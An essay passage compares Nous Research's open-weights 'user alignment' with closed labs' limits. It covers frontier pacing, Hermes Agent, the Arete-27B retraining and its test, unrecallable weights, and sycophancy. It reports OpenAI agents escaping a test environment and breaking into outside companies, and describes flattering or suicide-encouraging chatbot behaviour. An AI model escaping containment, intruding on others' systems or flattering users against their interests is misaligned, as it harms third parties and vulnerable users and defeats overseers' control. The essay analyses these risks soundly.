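The complaint about guardrails has some merit. A guardrail that is easy to get around stops a novelist who gives up after one refusal but not a poisoner who keeps trying. But that is also a reason to build a better guardrail, and Malhotra had recommended a sturdier method a year earlier. As for bias, every choice of what to refuse reflects somebody's judgement, including Nous's choice of three categories.

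The claim about pausing has become harder to assess since then, because the leading proposals now ask for less than a pause. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They agree with Malhotra that the world cannot slow AI down at present, but they treat this as a problem to work on.

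A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. One company can evidently pause for a while after such an incident, but getting its rivals to pause too is much harder.

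Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter. In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

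Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Malhotra and Amodei both think AI can't be stopped, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. If nobody can stop AI, somebody will build it, but it doesn't follow that everybody should have the weights. To conclude that, Malhotra also needs to assume that a few companies controlling AI is a worse danger than many people having it. Nous said as much in its announcement of Psyche, which doesn't carry Malhotra's name, writing that superintelligence "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs". Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, makes the same case from outside the company, calling concentrated power the greatest risk.

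Malhotra must also assume that open developers can stay close enough to the leading companies to be a real counterweight, and that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics* supports the second assumption with a comparison to Photoshop, arguing that doctored images would have fooled many more people if only a few had had the software. The argument is good for deception, where knowing that a trick exists is much of the defence, but weak for poison, because knowing that recipes exist does not protect anyone from being poisoned.

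Amodei's side has to assume that governments can tell when a company is approaching a dangerous capability and can make it wait, that the delay will be long enough to be useful, and that China will either cooperate or stay far enough behind. It must also trust the companies that hold the strongest models in the meantime, which is what Malhotra is least willing to do. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short and that development should stop (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Others object for different reasons, and Terry describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). So far the plan has produced voluntary steps by one company and no law, which is some evidence for Malhotra's pessimism.

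The two programmes need not always conflict. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Such rules could leave a model like Hermes unrestricted, and Willison noted Anthropic's statement that it had never sought a ban on open-weights models. The programmes would conflict if open developers reached the specified level. Regulators can watch a handful of large data centres more easily than thousands of scattered machines, so pacing becomes harder as Nous's training method improves. A waiting period would also have to come before publication, since a developer cannot hold back a model that others have already downloaded.

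## 2026: a model with chosen values, personal agents and the case for company limits

In August 2026 Malhotra returned to the subject on Peter Yang's podcast, in a conversation that Yang introduced as being about why open-source AI must win. Yang's chapter list includes nearly nine minutes on why AI models now sound the same and about seven on the safety dispute between open and closed models, but it doesn't include Malhotra's reasons. In his written takeaways, Yang says that Malhotra can swap the model behind Hermes Agent, Nous's personal assistant, and barely notice a change in personality, because the agent has gathered so much context about its user.

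### Hermes Agent

An agent is a program that lets a language model act, for example by running commands or sending messages. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes one that remembers earlier sessions, writes its own reusable skills and answers through more than twenty messaging services. The agent works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and through Nous's own service. Nous released it in February 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code.

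The user writes the agent's personality in a file called soul.md. Yang's file contains instructions to be helpful, avoid flattery and respect Yang's privacy in group chats. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent has to supply the personality and any relevant memories each time. A new model gets the same text as the one it replaces.

This changes Malhotra's case a good deal, because Nous had put user alignment into the weights of its Hermes models, while Hermes Agent puts it into text that belongs to the user and also works with closed models. The text can't do everything that retraining does. If a novelist described the prison commandant in soul.md, a model that had learned in training to refuse cruel speeches would probably still refuse to write them. But the novelist could take the characters and notes to another model, which is harder when a company keeps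 the assistant's memory on its own servers.

Another possible explanation for Malhotra's observation is that all models now sound the same, so swapping them makes little difference whatever the agent remembers. Swapping models in an agent with an empty memory would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Nous says people have cloned the agent's code more than 24 million times (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*), though one person can clone it many times. Nous raised the $90 million in October, in a round that valued it at $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. Dillon Rolnick, by then Nous's chief executive, wrote that the company had started by training Llama models to follow each user's views. A month later, Nous released a model it had trained towards particular views.

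### Arete-27B

Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B*, published on 6 November 2026, presents a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous post-trained "to reinforce Western values". Nous had seen the original model refuse politically sensitive questions, deflect them or answer them in the Chinese Communist Party's terms. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* had described Qwen as having no memory of Tiananmen Square.

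Nous made Arete by training Qwen on 29,236 answers from Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines. It had also trained the first Hermes on another model's answers. Nous chose an open model this time to avoid terms of use that restrict distillation, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*. It used no preference training for Arete.

For the test, Nous wrote 803 prompts in seven categories: democracy, free expression, education, the environment, privacy and surveillance, state ideology, and whether the state or the market should run the economy. For each prompt, Nous drew two to four facts from a dated English-language source. Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then graded each answer without being told which model had written it.

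Grok gave each answer a fact score from 0 to 5. If a prompt has four required facts, an answer that states three and omits the fourth scores 4, but denying the fourth lowers the score to 0, because a single contradicted fact cancels the rest. Grok separately checked whether the answer contained propaganda, meaning that it adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, and had to quote the offending phrase. An answer that attributes the account to the Party is not penalized. A plain refusal contains no propaganda but also states no facts, so the two scores have to be read together.

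| Model | Maker's country | Fact score (0–5) | Answers with propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | United States | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Arete-27B | United States, from a Chinese model | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 3.10 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | China | 2.32 | 22% |

The training cut propaganda from about 177 answers to about 7. The largest change was in freedom of expression, where Razzaq reported a fall from 60% to 1%. Arete's score on Nous's general test of agent skills hardly changed.

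Fact scores improved less. Arete still scored 0 for facts on 216 of the 803 prompts, compared with 359 for Qwen. Some of those zeros may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, since Google's Gemma had a lower fact score than Arete and almost no propaganda. GLM scored slightly higher than Arete on facts despite its 15% propaganda rate.

Nous built this test, chose the judge and the teacher, and then trained towards the result it wanted. It took sensible precautions, such as removing training prompts that overlapped the test and checking Grok's grades against human ones on 25 prompts. One would still expect a large improvement, and that improvement is weak evidence of how Arete handles other subjects or questions in Chinese.

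Other measurements of Qwen have a similar weakness. The companies Interpretic AI and Hirundo each published one in October, and each offers its own modified version of a Qwen model. In *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the anoni.net community (2026) had found no outside replication of either measurement by 1 November.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported a broader test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. Some Chinese models criticised their government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. So the problem Nous describes appears in its own data, but it varies by model.

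### Is Arete neutral?

Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) called Hermes 3 "neutrally-aligned". Nous Research described Hermes 4 the same way and added that it was "unencumbered by censorship". Arete fits the claim about censorship much better than the one about neutrality, because Nous gave the model a political direction and announced it in the title of the post.

In the post, Nous also says it is important for labs and researchers to keep creating models that "align with their values and worldviews". "Their" refers to the developers, so OpenAI and Alibaba could both endorse this position. It is hard to reconcile with models that follow each user's views.

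The stance is in the scoring rules, which count an answer as propaganda if it treats the official Chinese line as an equally valid account. That is fair for a question about whether soldiers shot protesters, because giving both versions equal weight would mislead the user. But one of the seven categories is state versus free market, a subject on which people in democracies disagree. An answer that gave the facts about a Chinese subsidy and then defended the policy would seem to count as propaganda too.

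Arete also conflicts somewhat with the reason Nous gives for building it. Nous complains that the leading labs "share a remarkably similar worldview" and warns that AI agents with the same outlook could all fail in the same way. Yet it made Arete by teaching a Chinese model to answer like an American one, so on these topics Arete adds to the sameness.

The best reply is that Nous removed a restriction the user never asked for. Chinese companies work under content rules, and somebody who asks Qwen about Tiananmen Square presumably wants to know what happened. People who disagree with Nous's changes can still use the original Qwen, and Arete's weights, training data and test are public. The data include both Qwen's and Inkling's answers to each prompt, so another developer could train a model in the opposite direction. Users don't have these options when a closed lab changes its model's political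 answers.

It may also be impossible to make Qwen neutral through removal alone. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports Hirundo's finding that removing safety training from Qwen models exposes existing political bias. Hirundo has a product to promote, but the finding is plausible, because a model trained on one-sided text can give one-sided answers without refusing anything. A developer who wants different answers then has to choose what those answers should be.

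This reply is a good defence of open weights, but it gives up on neutrality. With Arete, Nous offers a choice between models whose makers declare their leanings. That may be a more realistic aim than a model with no leanings, provided that users know which model they are getting and can still steer it. A user-aligned model would write a persuasive speech by a Party official if the novelist asked for one, but the scores in the table don't measure whether Arete would. The announcement carries only the company's name, so it doesn't show what Malhotra thinks of the model.

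### Harm to people outside the conversation

The novelist's working poison recipe raised an old objection to user alignment, that a model which does what its user wants will also help that user hurt other people. The objection is more pressing for computer break-ins, because a model can now carry them out itself. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in 2026 broke into at least two outside companies.

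Those agents came from a closed lab, and the incident doesn't show that any open model could do the same, but it does show what would be at stake if one could. An attacker using OpenAI's service has to get past its safeguards, while an attacker with equally capable open weights could train away the refusals and run no filters. Nous's 2024 argument that models have little direct agency is also harder to make now that Nous publishes Hermes Agent, which lets models run commands.

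Supporters of open weights can answer that defenders would have the same model. A hospital could use it to look for a way into its own network before a criminal did. They can add that OpenAI's agents caused damage even though the company keeps the weights of its leading models private.

Both points are sound, but the first depends on timing. The hospital has to find and repair its weaknesses while keeping its systems running, whereas the criminal needs only one weakness that the hospital missed. A closed lab can give defenders access to a model some weeks before anyone else, but publishing the weights gives it to both sides at the same time. If open models come out months after closed ones of similar ability, defenders still get some of this head start, but only if they use the closed models in the meantime. The argument for open release is therefore stronger for models that trail the leaders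 than for one that leads.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that hosts a model can ban an account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but a publisher loses these controls over copies people have downloaded. A flawed copy could therefore stay in use for years. Razzaq noted that a compressed copy of Arete takes up 17.2 gigabytes and suits a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen home user could buy.

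Hirundo's other October measurement may be an example of such a flaw. According to Mills, Hirundo found that a Qwen model for programming was 19% more likely to write vulnerable code for a "US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. If this is right, a host could replace the model for all its customers at once, while people running their own copies would each have to hear about the problem and download a corrected version.

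Malhotra began with the opposite worry, after OpenAI kept GPT-3 to itself. A publisher that can't recall a model also can't take it away from a novelist halfway through a book, or change the model's opinions overnight under government pressure. Nous could make Arete only because Alibaba had given up control of Qwen. Bans are also imperfect, because a determined person can open another account.

These benefits are real, but they don't depend on releasing every model. A developer could test each model before publication and hold back those that pass some level of danger, while still publishing models good enough for fiction, programming and most other work. Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a lab can publish a model later but can't take back weights it has already released. This is a reason for more caution as models become more capable, though it doesn't settle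 how dangerous a model must be before a lab should hold it back.

### A model that agrees too readily

A model that follows its user can also harm them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five leading assistants. In the human comparisons that developers use for preference training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

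OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse by rewarding answers that users liked.

More serious allegations followed in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. Other complaints filed that year allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions or suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September and has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

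Malhotra could fairly point out that the suits concern a closed model, so if the allegations are true, company control did not protect these users. An advocate of user alignment could also say that a company has a commercial reason to keep people chatting, and so to flatter them, which does not apply when people run a model on their own computers. Malhotra and Yang discussed how to stop an AI saying "you're absolutely right", and Yang's soul.md offers one practical answer, an instruction against flattery.

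That answer usefully separates what people want in general from what they want at a given moment. Someone could write on a calm day that the agent should challenge wild ideas and suggest calling a friend. The agent could then justifiably disagree with its user later while still following the user's own values. But this only works for people who foresee the problem. A lonely teenager is unlikely to have written such an instruction, and someone who did write it can delete it during a delusion. An agent that remembers months of conversation might also be drawn further into a false belief than one that starts fresh.

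Nous has partly accepted this, since its refusal test scores models higher for refusing some requests about suicide and self-harm. Anyone with the weights can still train that refusal away. If adults want to do so, the dispute is over how far a company should protect people from their own choices. That dispute is easier to settle for children, because few people think a child's instructions should override every protection.

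### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's published position partly overlaps with Malhotra's. Its Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI asks models to follow the intent behind a user's instructions, not just the literal wording. But it ranks its own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Users can change many defaults, such as the model's tone, but they cannot override OpenAI's firmest rules.

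On most requests, this leaves little disagreement. A model that is faithful to the novelist's intent should write the commandant's speech, and if it refuses, the novelist can complain on the basis of OpenAI's own principles. But a model may not follow its company's published principles, and OpenAI's models scored low on Nous's refusal test in 2025.

OpenAI and Nous still differ on how literally a model should take an instruction. OpenAI wants its models to look for the intent behind it, so a model may sometimes conclude that the person would not really want what they typed. Nous trained Hermes 3 to follow instructions exactly. OpenAI's approach could protect someone in a crisis, but it could also lead a model to overrule an adult who meant exactly what they typed. Yang's soul.md falls somewhere between the two because it lets users say in advance how they want to be overruled.

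The deeper difference is over who can change the boundaries. Both companies set some, since Nous rewarded refusals in three categories, and since Arete both have also trained a model towards values they chose. But a user of OpenAI's service cannot remove a boundary that OpenAI has decided to keep, even if they understand the risk, whereas someone who downloads a Nous model can remove one if they have the data and hardware to retrain it. Malhotra's position requires that users keep that power, while OpenAI's requires at least some boundaries to hold against users who want them removed. The clearest reason for such boundaries is that a poisoner could ask for a working recipe.
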